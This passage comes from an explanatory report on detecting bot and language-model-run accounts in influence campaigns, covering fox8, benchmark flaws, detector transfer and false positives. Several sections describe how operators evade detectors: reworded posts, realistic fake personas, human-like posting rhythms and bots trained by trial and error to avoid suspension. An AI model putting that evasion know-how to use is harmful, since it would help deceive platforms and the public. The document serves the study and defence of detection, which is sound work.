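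Researchers can also remove the slogan and run the analysis again. If the accounts no longer cluster, only the slogan linked them. If they still share obscure links, the same edited images and the same odd timing, a common operator becomes more plausible. *Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (2023) uses a related but weaker safeguard, ignoring pairs of accounts seen sharing an item only once.

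Comparing the accounts with ordinary participants in the same debate is an even stronger check. Iannucci and colleagues cite a study in which different states' operations appeared to be coordinated, but the finding no longer had statistical support once the researchers added such a comparison group. For a protest, the comparison should include people who attended or who had supported the cause for years. Reading the posts can then reveal other reasons for matching posts, such as a share button, a public call to post at eight o'clock or a campaign page with ready-made text. None of these checks proves who runs the accounts. Proving that may require registration records or login data that only the platform holds.

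### What commercial monitors disclose

Outsiders can examine much of the academic work described here. Pacheco and colleagues published their code and data, and Botometer's developers put their labelled accounts in a public repository. Companies that sell monitoring usually share their conclusions more freely than what others would need to reproduce them. The Cyabra chief executive's remark about his grandmother, for example, reveals two of the cues his software uses, but not how much each one counts, what the threshold is or how many real people the software flags. The company's 80% confidence in its Twitter estimate could refer to the overall percentage or to individual verdicts, and it is neither a precision nor a false-positive rate.

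Companies have a commercial reason to keep their detection methods secret, but a better reason is that operators who know the exact cues can avoid them. Yang, Varol and colleagues raise a similar worry about academic research that shows how to evade detectors. But a company can keep its model private and still publish its definition of an inauthentic account, how it chose the sample, and its error rates on accounts that outsiders have labelled. It could also let independent researchers check a random sample of the flagged accounts under a confidentiality agreement, which would test the verdicts without showing operators how to evade detection.

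## Detecting accounts run by language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give each of a thousand fake accounts its own biography, opinions and writing style. They can also hold conversations, which older bots did badly. This makes many of the cues that detectors relied on less useful, even against operators who know nothing about how detectors work.

### Old cues and lasting ones

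Identical text used to be one of the easiest cues for detecting bots. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* uses the term CopyPasta for campaigns in which many accounts share a single message word for word. A language model can reword the message for each account, so a search for copies no longer finds them. A search for similar meanings would also turn up people who sincerely hold the opinion.

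Random usernames and empty profiles are weaker cues too. *AI-driven disinformation* describes a network of nearly 1,000 fake accounts that US authorities exposed in July 2024. Russian intelligence services ran it with a program called Meliorator, which gave the accounts realistic photographs, plausible names, and backstories that included political views and local ties.

Timing has also become less revealing, according to *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study by the company Two Six Technologies of inauthentic pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. The accounts halved their output and posted more slowly. More of the pro-Russian ones fell silent for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person would. Operators also reused old accounts for new campaigns, so rules that flag new accounts would miss them. But the company counted only accounts that persisted over time,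 so X may have caused part of the change by removing the fastest posters sooner. The company's definition of inauthentic accounts also includes fake accounts that people run by hand.

An account's history can still help expose it. Two Six Technologies found an account that identified itself with the United States but shared a video smearing Armenia's prime minister during an Armenian election. A sudden change of subject, language or apparent location may mean that an account has a new operator, though people also move and take up new causes. Shared infrastructure, such as several websites on one server, and group behaviour also remain useful cues. Accounts that word their posts differently may still promote the same sites and boost one another. As with older bots, though, real supporters may do the same.

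### Who wrote the text and who runs the account

Whether software wrote a post and whether software runs the account are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers occur.

| | Software wrote the text | A person wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Software runs the account** | An invented voter whose replies come from a language model | A bot that reposts a politician's speeches |
| **A person runs the account** | A protester who uses a chatbot to translate her post | A protester who types her own post |

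A text detector can help determine whether a machine wrote a post, but not whether a program runs the account. If a protester posts a machine translation of their own words, a detector may correctly identify the text as machine-written. A newspaper that then calls the protester a bot has made its own mistake. Text detectors also give no reason to suspect a bot that only reposts speeches written by people.

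People may also direct accounts whose posts are entirely machine-written. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who use AI to produce content, centrally managed networks of invented personas, and "swarms" of AI agents that coordinate and adapt. They found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale.

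### The fox8 botnet

The best-documented network of language-model bots was discovered because its operator was careless. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing a request. They found 9,112 accounts that had posted it between October 2022 and April 2023. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 76 seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's output, so the phrase alone was not reliable evidence that an account was a bot.

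Some of the likely bots kept linking to the same three websites. Yang and Menczer identified 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of them, and named the network "fox8" after one of the sites. All three web addresses were registered within two days in February 2023 and led to the same server. The accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency, so the case shows what such a network can look like but not how common such networks are in politics.

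Individually, the accounts looked ordinary. Most were more than seven years old, and they mixed original posts, replies and retweets. Many posted selfies stolen from other sites. Botometer gave nearly all of them human-like scores, so its recall was close to zero when the threshold was set at the midpoint of its scale. The connections between the accounts were more revealing. Each followed about 13 others in the network, with much less variation than is normal on Twitter. Fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to have replied to one another as accounts in a comparison group that had posted the same ChatGPT phrase.

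Yang and Menczer also tested two programs for detecting machine-written text. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to the tweets that contained ChatGPT's refusals. OpenAI's detector did better when they averaged its scores over each account's tweets. On the 1,140 bots and an equal number of human accounts, the best threshold gave an F1 score of 0.84. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

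That threshold produced too many false positives. It flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, or 41%. The researchers examined the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the false positives had posted just one or two very short tweets, and even "thank you" and "amen" scored above the threshold.

### What slips leave out

A search for accidental refusals finds only accounts whose operators don't check what they post and whose language model refuses some requests. All 1,140 accounts counted in the fox8 botnet had posted the phrase used in the search, so the count leaves out any members that never posted it. Careful operators may behave quite differently, and a detector tested only on careless ones may miss them.

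Self-revealing tweets also give a distorted picture of what the bots were doing. About 81% of the 1,205 that Yang and Menczer classified were refusals to write harmful, hateful or negative content. Such content may have made up a smaller share of the operator's requests, because a model is more likely to refuse to write it. Suppose an operator makes 100 abusive requests and 900 harmless ones, and the model refuses 40% of the abusive requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Of the 49 refusals, 40 (82%) are responses to abusive requests, although only 10% of the requests were abusive.

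Influence campaigns still sometimes publish text that accidentally reveals their use of a language model. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines one AI-driven campaign whose text included leaked instructions to the model. Such mistakes are good evidence about the campaigns that make them, but they can't show what share of all campaigns use language models.

### Training detectors on imitations

Researchers can avoid depending on slips by generating the machine-written posts themselves. Earlier collections often consisted of human posts that a model had rephrased. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had models impersonate particular people instead. They started with 73,521 messages by 6,326 Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. One model wrote a short description of each user from up to ten past conversations.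 Another was given a thread in which that user had posted and wrote a reply of similar length as that user. In some versions, it was also given the user's responses in five similar threads. Using two writing models of different sizes, the team produced 263,594 pairs of human and machine-written messages.

They trained detectors on some users' messages and tested them on others'. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random machine-written message above a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best detector reached 0.97 on the imitations but only 0.71 on the fox8 data, which was not used to train it. None of the others exceeded 0.72 on fox8. A detector built with an older approach, training on rephrased posts, fell from 0.97 on its own data to 0.58 outside it.

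Judging whole accounts worked much better than judging single messages. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of each account's messages, one detector's AUC on the fox8 dataset rose from 0.72 to 0.99. With only 20 messages per account, it was about 0.97.

Averaging helps because errors on different messages partly cancel out. If the errors were independent and the scores normally distributed, the AUC for 20 messages would be Φ(√20 × Φ⁻¹(0.72)), or about 0.995, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The actual AUC is probably lower because a person's messages resemble each other, so someone who writes stiffly may get a high score on most of them. The method should also work less well on accounts that mix human and machine-written posts. If software wrote only one in ten of an account's posts, the gap between the average scores would shrink to a tenth of its size, and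 the AUC by the same calculation would be about 0.6.

Detection was harder when the model writing the messages was larger or had seen more of the user's past conversations, and when messages were under 50 characters. It was much harder in Chinese, where the best AUC was 0.73. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that the fox8 bots are old and revealed themselves, so a detector that catches them may work less well on current ones. They also say that nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically.

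The people in the human half of the fox8 data posted their tweets years before ChatGPT existed, so none of them could have used it to translate or polish a post. The near-perfect result therefore doesn't show whether the detector would mistake a protester who does this for a bot.

### From single posts to campaigns

A detector that is unreliable on single posts may still reveal a sudden burst of machine-written ones. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of human posts. If people write 200 posts about a rumour in an hour, it should flag about 10, give or take 3. If it flags 40, chance is an unlikely explanation. But this assumes that the detector's errors are independent. If 200 union members post slightly edited versions of the same formal statement, the detector may flag nearly all of them.

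In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) groups classifications of individual messages by time, user and topic to find what he calls micro-campaigns. He tested the method by planting GPT-written messages in real streams of posts, and it recovered clear patterns of the planted campaigns. He then applied it to data from the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content, as well as coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics.

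The planted campaigns are the stronger evidence, because Grimme knew which messages were artificial, while nobody knows which election posts were. A steady rate of false positives would not by itself produce an increase, but growing use of chatbots by ordinary voters would. The election result is therefore better evidence of a rise in machine-written text than of a rise in automated accounts.

Researchers can also look for coordination first and examine the text afterwards. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) used a text detector to describe what coordinated accounts were posting before the same election. The detector's precision ranged from 87% to 97% in a check on about 2,000 posts from several platforms. The researchers accepted lower recall to misclassify fewer legitimate users. Because this approach identifies a group before examining its text, a detector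 error may misdescribe the group's posts but doesn't add anyone to the group.

### Whether people can tell

People have not done well at recognising language-model accounts. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), 1,095 people each read two discussions and marked which of the first five replies in each came from bots. They were right 42% of the time. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people who could talk to the accounts before judging them were also right 42% of the time.

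Both figures are below the 50% expected from tossing a coin, but they don't show that people's instincts were worse than guessing, because bots had written 85% of the replies in the collection from which the discussions came and participants tended to assume that replies were human. Someone who marked every reply as a bot's would probably have scored far higher without any skill. Only two participants judged all ten replies correctly, about as many as expected from tossing coins (1,095/2¹⁰ ≈ 1). The bots used GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how well people would detect current models.

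Combining many people's judgements with software may work better. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots and 225 human accounts, only 86 of them active. The bots learned by trial and error, with rewards for gaining followers and shifting opinions and penalties for getting suspended. The learning program controlled when the bots posted, how positive their posts were and whom they followed, so the experiment tests adaptive behaviour more than fluent writing.

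Each day, participants reported accounts they suspected. La Gatta and colleagues gave more weight to reports from people with better track records and compared the results with those of AI detectors.

| Who judged the accounts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| **People's combined reports** | 67% | 51% |
| **Best single AI detector, after retraining** | 71% | 79% |
| **AI detectors combined** | 83% | 68% |
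| **People and AI detectors combined** | 87% | 68% |

The table shows the most precise of several ways to combine the verdicts. Adding people's reports raised precision by four points but did not increase the share of bots found. One reason is that nobody reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 of the bots. Agreement between reports was still useful, since 63% of accounts with two reports were bots, compared with 47% of those with one.

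These results probably overstate the accuracy of all the methods that used AI. The researchers retrained the detectors on labelled accounts from the same experiment, which a platform wouldn't have when a new campaign began. Without retraining, no detector's precision exceeded 56%, and one detector called every account a bot. The researchers also weighted people's reports by how well those people had judged the same accounts. La Gatta and colleagues report an even higher F1 score, 0.801, for another way of combining people and AI, but that can't be right, because F1 never exceeds the average of precision and recall, and both were below 0.75.

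Precision also depends on the share of accounts that are bots. The detector that labeled every account a bot had a precision of 51%, so about half of the accounts in the test must have been bots, compared with 26% on the network as a whole. If 26% of the test accounts had been bots, the combined method's precision would have been about 70% instead of 87%, assuming the same error rates.

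## Why test scores overstate accuracy

Published accuracy figures for many detectors are above 90%. Researchers usually get these figures by testing a detector on accounts from the same collection as the accounts it was trained on. During an election, the detector has to classify accounts that nobody has labelled, some from botnets nobody has seen before, and it is often much less accurate.

### How a detector gets its score

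Researchers train a detector on part of a labelled collection of accounts, often 70% or 80% of it, and test it on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the collection into five parts, train and test five times, holding out a different part for testing each time, and average the results. A labelled collection that many teams use is called a benchmark.

Testing a detector on held-out accounts from the same collection shows whether it has merely memorised individual accounts, but not whether it has learned some peculiarity of the whole collection, which the held-out accounts share.

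Researchers often summarise the result as ROC-AUC, usually shortened to AUC. This is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The table below shows the calculation for six invented accounts.

| Account | Label | Bot score | Recall if this account and all above it are flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Bot | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
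| **B** | Human | 0.8 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **C** | Bot | 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **D** | Bot | 0.6 | 1 | 1/3 |
| **E** | Human | 0.4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| **F** | Human | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The easiest way to find the area under the curve (AUC) is to count pairs. Three bots and three humans make nine pairs of one bot and one human. Bot A scores higher than all three humans, and C and D each score higher than two, so the bot scores higher in seven of the nine pairs. The AUC is therefore 7/9, or 0.78. A perfect ranking would give 1.

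AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the accounts. If every score were halved, the AUC would still be 0.78, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector would flag no accounts instead of four. A high AUC therefore doesn't mean the detector works well at the threshold a researcher chose.

A detector can also score well because the test accounts were unrealistic. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.977 for a detector that uses account age, follower counts and other profile data instead of text. The test used five-fold cross-validation on 2,432 Twitter accounts. But 46% of the humans had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, and the humans had gained an average of 741 followers a day. Many of them were evidently celebrities or organisations. Celebrities are much easier to distinguish from bots than the ordinary voters and protesters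 whom a detector would have to judge. Using the badge alone would give an AUC of ½ + (0.46 − 0.01)/2, or about 0.73. Katyal also ran the detector on 100 accounts from another collection, but they had no labels, so its accuracy on them is unknown.

### Where the labels come from

*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers collected and labelled 28 Twitter datasets, four of which combine others. Each method of finding bots misses some.

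| Source of the bots | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand labelling** | Paid workers judged the accounts in TwiBot-20 | Bots that look human to the labellers |
| **Purchases** | Researchers bought fake followers from online vendors | Bots that do more than follow people |
| **Spam lists** | Researchers looked for accounts posting links on public blacklists | Bots that post no blacklisted links |
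| **Self-declared bots** | Botwiki-2019 lists openly automated accounts, such as ones that post computer-generated art | Bots that pose as people |
| **Decoy accounts** | Researchers set up fake profiles and collected the accounts these attracted | Bots that leave strangers alone |

The human accounts can be just as unrepresentative. One collection consists of verified celebrities, and another of people who followed a research project's account and passed a test designed to block software. In the spam-list collection, an account counted as genuine if it had not posted a malicious link, so a political bot that never posted one would be labeled human.

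Purchased followers are also unusually easy to catch. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues bought 3,351 of them in April 2013. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (2017) reports that Twitter later suspended 73.5% of them, but less than 5% of the accounts in each of three groups of newer bots, which the researchers called social spambots.

### How well people recognise newer bots

One of those three groups consisted of almost 1,000 automated accounts that a marketing firm ran for a candidate in the 2014 election for mayor of Rome. The accounts had stolen photos, invented biographies and thousands of followers. They posted a few tweets a day, mostly quotations, songs and videos. Whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted him within minutes. Some people tried to start conversations with them.

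Cresci and colleagues paid 247 people from 42 countries to label accounts that the researchers had already classified. At least three people judged each account, and the majority verdict was correct for 91% of the older spambots and 92% of the genuine accounts, but for only 328 of the 1,393 newer "social spambots", or 24%. The first two figures are probably too high, because the researchers kept only participants who had correctly answered more than 70% of test questions about easy cases, including older spambots and genuine accounts.

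With errors on this scale, a benchmark could score a bad detector above a perfect one. Suppose annotators with the same error rates label 1,000 social spambots and 1,000 humans, and get about 235 of the bots and 920 of the humans right. A perfect detector would match only about 1,155 of the 2,000 labels and appear to be 58% accurate, while a detector that copied all the annotators' mistakes would appear to be 100% accurate. Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong if they share the same mistaken idea of what a bot looks like, or the same partisan bias.

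Cresci and colleagues labelled the social spambots by comparing their timelines, which exposed similarities that people judging one account at a time could not see. They then tested several detectors, including one of their own that represents each account's actions as a string of letters, like a DNA sequence, and looks for long strings that many accounts share. It found 97% of the Rome bots. BotOrNot, the early version of Botometer, found 21% of them, but 95% of another group that advertised products on Amazon. A single recall figure for BotOrNot would therefore have depended almost entirely on which group was in the test.

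The letter-string method may be better at finding coordinated bots, but the test labels were biased in its favour. Automated accounts that behaved unlike the others were less likely to be labelled "bot", so missing them did little to lower the method's score.

### The earthquake question

Schutzman and his co-authors wanted to study harmful information and first needed to remove bots from their data. Walsh reports in *Study finds bot detection software isn’t as accurate as it seems* that an off-the-shelf program immediately classified 99% of the accounts in one dataset correctly. Schutzman said they assumed they had done something wrong.

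To find out why the task was so easy, Hays and colleagues trained small decision trees, with at most four questions in a row, and compared them with the best published result on each benchmark. On nine of the ten benchmarks where they could compare accuracy, the small trees came within ten percentage points of the best detector.

Cresci-2017 is a widely used benchmark made up of the accounts from the 2017 spambot study. It contains 3,474 humans and 10,894 bots, so a program that called every account a bot would be 76% accurate. A decision tree that checked only whether an account had used the word "earthquake" was 98% accurate.

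The word separated humans from bots because of how the researchers had found the humans. The 2017 study describes them as a random sample of people who had answered a simple question. Hays and colleagues looked up several of them and found that they had tweeted about an earthquake, then received an automated reply asking for more information. Cresci's team later confirmed that the accounts came from its earlier work on using Twitter to monitor natural disasters. The labels were probably correct, but a detector could score 98% by learning who had mentioned an earthquake, and it would then call almost everyone in any other collection a bot.

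Other benchmarks had similar shortcuts. On TwiBot-20, a decision tree that checked only whether an account was verified was 82% accurate, five percentage points below the best detector. Its creators had started from well-known users and worked outwards through their connections. They automatically labelled verified accounts as human, but discarded other accounts when annotators disagreed too much. In another benchmark, an account's creation date was a strong clue. The researchers had used decoys to collect spammers for about eight months from December 2009, and few of the spammers' accounts had been created more than a month before collection began.

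The small trees did worst on a dataset of Italian retweeters, where they were 22 points less accurate than the best detector. The dataset's creators had identified bots by suspicious retweet timing, but Hays and colleagues didn't have the timing data. With those data, a simple rule might have done much better there too.

### Tests on unfamiliar bots

A better test is to leave a whole group of bots out of the training data, then test the detector on that group. Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018), in *LOBO*, called this "leave one botnet out". They gathered more than 1.5 million bots of 20 kinds, including some 357,000 accounts that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels. To stop the largest botnets from dominating, they drew 500 accounts from each group that was large enough and added an equal number of humans. They trained one detector on all the groups and another on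 all but one, tested both on the omitted group, and repeated this 100 times for each group.

Average accuracy fell from 94.29% to 57.51% when the group of bots being tested was missing from the training data. The detector recognised 98.14% of one unfamiliar botnet, whose accounts posted a burst of links soon after creation and then stopped posting, but only 0.71% of one group of social spambots. Because each missing group contained only bots, the results for these groups measure recall and give no information about false positives.

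Training the detector on a few examples often solved the problem. In a follow-up test, it found under 1% of that group of social spambots with no examples, 72% with eight and 95% with 32. For bots caught by decoy accounts, however, even 256 examples raised the share it found only from 80% to 84%. A platform that finds a few members of a new botnet may therefore be able to catch the rest quickly, but finding those first few may take too long during a short campaign.

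Hays and colleagues applied the same idea to whole datasets. They trained random forests on all but one benchmark and tested them on the one left out, so both the humans and the bots were unfamiliar. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Benchmark left out | Score on the training benchmarks | Score on the one left out |
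|---|---|---|
| **Gilani-2017** | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| **RTbust-2019** | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| **TwiBot-20** | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| **Feedback-2019** | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| **Stock-2018** | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| **Caverlee-2011** | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| **Yang-2013** | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| **Midterm-2018** | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **Cresci-2015** | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| **Cresci-2017** | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The first seven average 0.56, only slightly better than guessing. Hays and colleagues attribute the three exceptions to shared accounts or similar collection methods. Cresci-2015 and Cresci-2017, for example, contain the same purchased followers.

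These forests used only four counts per account: followers, accounts followed, tweets and Twitter lists it was on. They were mediocre even on familiar data, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy a detector with a thousand features would lose on unfamiliar data. Hays and colleagues got similar results when they trained on one dataset and tested on another using all the features the two shared, but a detector that also analyzed the tweets might have lost less accuracy.

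Training a separate detector for each kind of bot, as Botometer's developers did, may not solve the problem either. A decision tree with one question separated two collections of fake followers with a balanced accuracy of 0.94. Another small tree could usually identify which of seven spam collections a spammer came from. Bots of the same kind differed between collections, so a detector trained on one collection of fake followers may not detect those in another.

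More elaborate detectors have also failed on unfamiliar accounts. One of them, BotBuster, combines posts, profiles and posting patterns. La Gatta and colleagues trained it on three benchmarks in turn, then ran each version on the accounts from their five-day experiment.

| BotBuster's training data | Accuracy on that benchmark | Accuracy in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Cresci-2017** | 97.1% | 51.9% |
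| **Caverlee-2011** | 89.9% | 42.9% |
| **TwiBot-20** | 81.9% | 55.8% |

Random guessing would have been about 50% accurate. The version with the best benchmark score did not perform best in the experiment. The experiment was an unusually hard test because the bots had learned to avoid detection and the paid participants may not have behaved like Twitter users. Accuracy might fall less in a real election.

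Detectors can transfer poorly even within a single dataset. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) split a dataset into ten communities of connected users and found that supervised network detectors trained on some communities generalised poorly to others.

Some newer methods do better. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to detect bots on 13 older datasets and tested on two later ones. Another language model first summarised each account's posts by theme, mood, style and purpose. During training, a separate program tried to guess which dataset each account came from, and the detector had to learn to describe accounts in a way that made this difficult. This targets the quirks that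 Hays and colleagues found.

The new detector was 79.8% accurate on TwiBot-20, compared with 71.3% for a simple neural network using profile data. Labelling every account a bot would be about 56% accurate, so the detector had clearly learned something that carried over from its training data. But a rule that checks only whether an account is verified is 82% accurate on the same benchmark. The comparison is a little unfair because that rule came from TwiBot-20 itself, but the detector's training data included a collection of verified celebrities, so it may have learned the same shortcut. Removing the techniques meant to hide each account's source lowered the detector's accuracy by less than three points.

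Qiao and colleagues report 96.4% accuracy on the other dataset, which contains the fox8 bots. That figure is weaker evidence because some of the dataset's human accounts may also be in the older training collections.

### The reply from bot researchers

In the 2025 version of *Demystifying Misconceptions*, Cresci and colleagues defend the field against criticism from Hays and colleagues. They argue that bots in a botnet naturally resemble one another because one operator creates them for one purpose, so a dataset of bots will have peculiarities however carefully researchers collect it.

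This explains well why Echeverría's detector missed unfamiliar botnets. It doesn't explain the earthquake question, because the humans in the dataset were the ones who tweeted about earthquakes. The verified badges in TwiBot-20 also belonged to humans. Both peculiarities came from how researchers chose and labelled accounts, and different choices would have avoided them.

Cresci and colleagues also argue that nobody can build a complete and unbiased dataset of bots, because that would require a random sample of all bots, including those in hidden botnets whose number and size are unknown. They are right, and it would be unreasonable to demand such a dataset. But readers then have more reason to distrust a benchmark score, since no one knows how the hidden bots differ from the known ones. Researchers can still improve an incomplete dataset. For instance, they could draw the humans and the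 bots from the same conversation, so that a detector can't tell them apart by topic.

Cresci and colleagues also object that the criticism was not new. They cite warnings going back to 2013 and accuse Hays and colleagues of seeming original by leaving out earlier work. They are right that it was not new, since Echeverría and colleagues had shown the fall in accuracy five years earlier. But the charge of omission is overstated. Hays and colleagues say their transfer test builds on that study, and they cite at least two of the five works that Cresci and colleagues list as missing.

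The warning is old but may still hold, because many researchers still use the same benchmarks. *BotUmc* (2025) tested a new detector on the standard splits of Cresci-2015, TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22. *RoGBot* (2025) used only the social spambots and genuine accounts from Cresci-2017, to make the test harder and more realistic. This removed the easiest bots but kept the humans who tweeted about earthquakes.

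Hays and colleagues used tiny decision trees, each trained on one dataset, to show how little a detector needs to learn to score well on a benchmark. They explicitly did not propose using the trees to find bots. Cresci and colleagues call it unfair to compare the trees with general-purpose detectors, but this objection would apply only if the trees were meant for that use. They also accept that such a comparison can expose biases in a dataset, and they warn against features that researchers used to select or label the accounts, such as verification. Hays and colleagues found the same flaw, but Cresci and colleagues describe it as a mistake by whoever trains the detector.

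The strongest point in the reply is that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised detectors, which learn from labelled accounts. Unsupervised methods, which look for groups of accounts that behave alike, don't need labels for training and could still find a botnet that nobody has seen before, so the study doesn't justify dismissing all bot detection. However, unsupervised methods still need labelled accounts for testing, and a poorly chosen set of human accounts can inflate their scores too. Botometer, which supplied many of the best-known estimates of bots in elections, is a supervised detector, and its developers trained it on several of these collections.

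## Base rates, thresholds and false positives

Even if a detector's error rates were no higher on unfamiliar accounts than in tests, its precision would fall as bots became rarer. A short formula shows by how much.

### From error rates to precision

In a debate with *N* accounts, a detector flags *N* × base rate × recall bots and *N* × (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate humans. Precision is the number of flagged bots divided by the number of all flagged accounts. *N* cancels out, which leaves:

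precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Medical researchers use the same formula for disease tests. They call the result the positive predictive value, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains.

Katyal tested a detector that combined account history with text on 730 labelled accounts. It flagged 282 of the 314 bots (a recall of 89.8%) and 9 of the 416 humans (a false-positive rate of 2.2%), so its precision was 97%. But 43% of the test accounts were bots. With the same error rates, precision would be 88% if 15% of accounts were bots, 69% if 5% were, and 46% if 2% were. The detector would probably flag ordinary voters more often than it flagged the celebrities in its test. If its false-positive rate doubled and 2% of accounts were bots, precision would be 30%.

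The calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, about 42 for this detector. If 2% of accounts are bots, a flag raises the odds from 1:49 to 42:49, a probability of 46%.

### Botometer at a 15% base rate

Many published bot percentages come from Botometer. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested version 3 on accounts that should have been easy to classify. They used 516 members of the German parliament, 502 members of the US Congress, 928 obvious bots (mostly English-language ones that say they are automated), and 27 German-language bots. They added 699 bots and 1,462 humans that Botometer's developers had labelled by hand and used to train it.

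Rauchfleisch and Kaiser requested a score for each of the 4,134 accounts every day from 3 March to 2 June 2019, then averaged the resulting 374,724 scores by account. They used the score that ignores language because many of the accounts tweeted in German.

Bots made up 40% of these accounts, far more than on Twitter as a whole. To get a more realistic mix, the researchers drew accounts at random, with repeats, until they had 15,000 bots and 85,000 humans. They then applied a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study had used to count bots among the followers of German parties. Precision was 0.59 and recall was 0.2.

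With that recall, Botometer flagged 3,000 of the 15,000 bots and missed 12,000. At a precision of 0.59, it also flagged about 2,085 humans, who were only 2.45% of the 85,000 humans but 41% of the flagged accounts. The table shows what the same error rates would produce at other base rates.

| True share of bots | Share of accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 11.2% | 89% |
| **15%** | 5.1% | 59% |
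| **5%** | 3.3% | 30% |
| **2%** | 2.8% | 14% |
| **0%** | 2.5% | 0% |

If 2% of accounts were bots, six out of seven flagged accounts would belong to people. In a debate with no bots, a researcher would still report 2.5% of the accounts as bots.

It is hard to know which row applies. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* reports published estimates for Twitter of about 9% to 21%, which would put precision between 45% and 68%. Individual samples vary more widely. Bots made up 43% of one labelled sample of Twitter accounts that *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026) uses to check its model, whereas Twitter put false and spam accounts at under 5% of its daily users.

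Botometer did worse when Rauchfleisch and Kaiser combined the German politicians with the 928 mostly English-language bots. At the same threshold and a 15% base rate, precision was 0.24 and recall 0.1, so Botometer would flag about 1,500 bots and 4,750 humans per 100,000 accounts. The false-positive rate was about 5.6%, more than double the rate in the full collection. Most of the bots were not German, so this only approximates a test of Botometer on a German debate. Botometer did much better when the same 928 bots were combined with the US politicians, so the difference came entirely from how it scored the politicians. Language may be one reason, but many of the wrongly flagged politicians had also hardly tweeted.

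Botometer's developers raised two objections. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues argued that politicians often have media teams who use scheduling tools, so some of the supposed false positives may have been partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser responded by checking all 27 of the politicians' accounts that scored above 0.76. They found one that might count as automated, because its owner had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter too. This answers the objection, unless the other 26 politicians hid their automation well.

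The other objection was that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser could not score accounts that Twitter had since suspended. If Twitter removes the most obvious bots first, the remaining ones are harder to detect and the measured recall is too low. This could have affected the results for the accounts the developers had labelled, where about 15% of the bots were missing from the analysis. But about 16% of the humans were missing too, and the objection does not apply to the politicians whom Botometer wrongly flagged.

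Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge that version 4 performed better overall. Its developers tested it on Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's sample of German politicians and mostly English-language bots, and report an F1 score of 0.80 with the Botwiki bots left out of its training data. However, nearly two-thirds of those accounts were bots, so precision would probably be much lower in a real debate.

Studies that weren't designed to test for low precision have also found it. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news, used Botometer to check its sample for bots. The researchers examined by hand all 272 accounts that scored above 0.4 and suspected only 11 of being bots. If they were right, precision at that threshold was 4%.

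### Scores that cross the threshold

The table gives the share of accounts whose classification changed, meaning that their daily score was above the threshold on at least one day and below it on at least one other.

| Accounts | Bot score, threshold 0.76 | Automation probability, threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly English-language bots** | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| **German-language bots** | 22.2% | 33.3% |
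| **Bots labelled by Botometer's developers** | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| **German politicians** | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| **Humans labelled by Botometer's developers** | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| **US politicians** | 0.6% | 1.0% |

The right-hand column uses a separate Botometer number, explained below, with a threshold taken from another published study.

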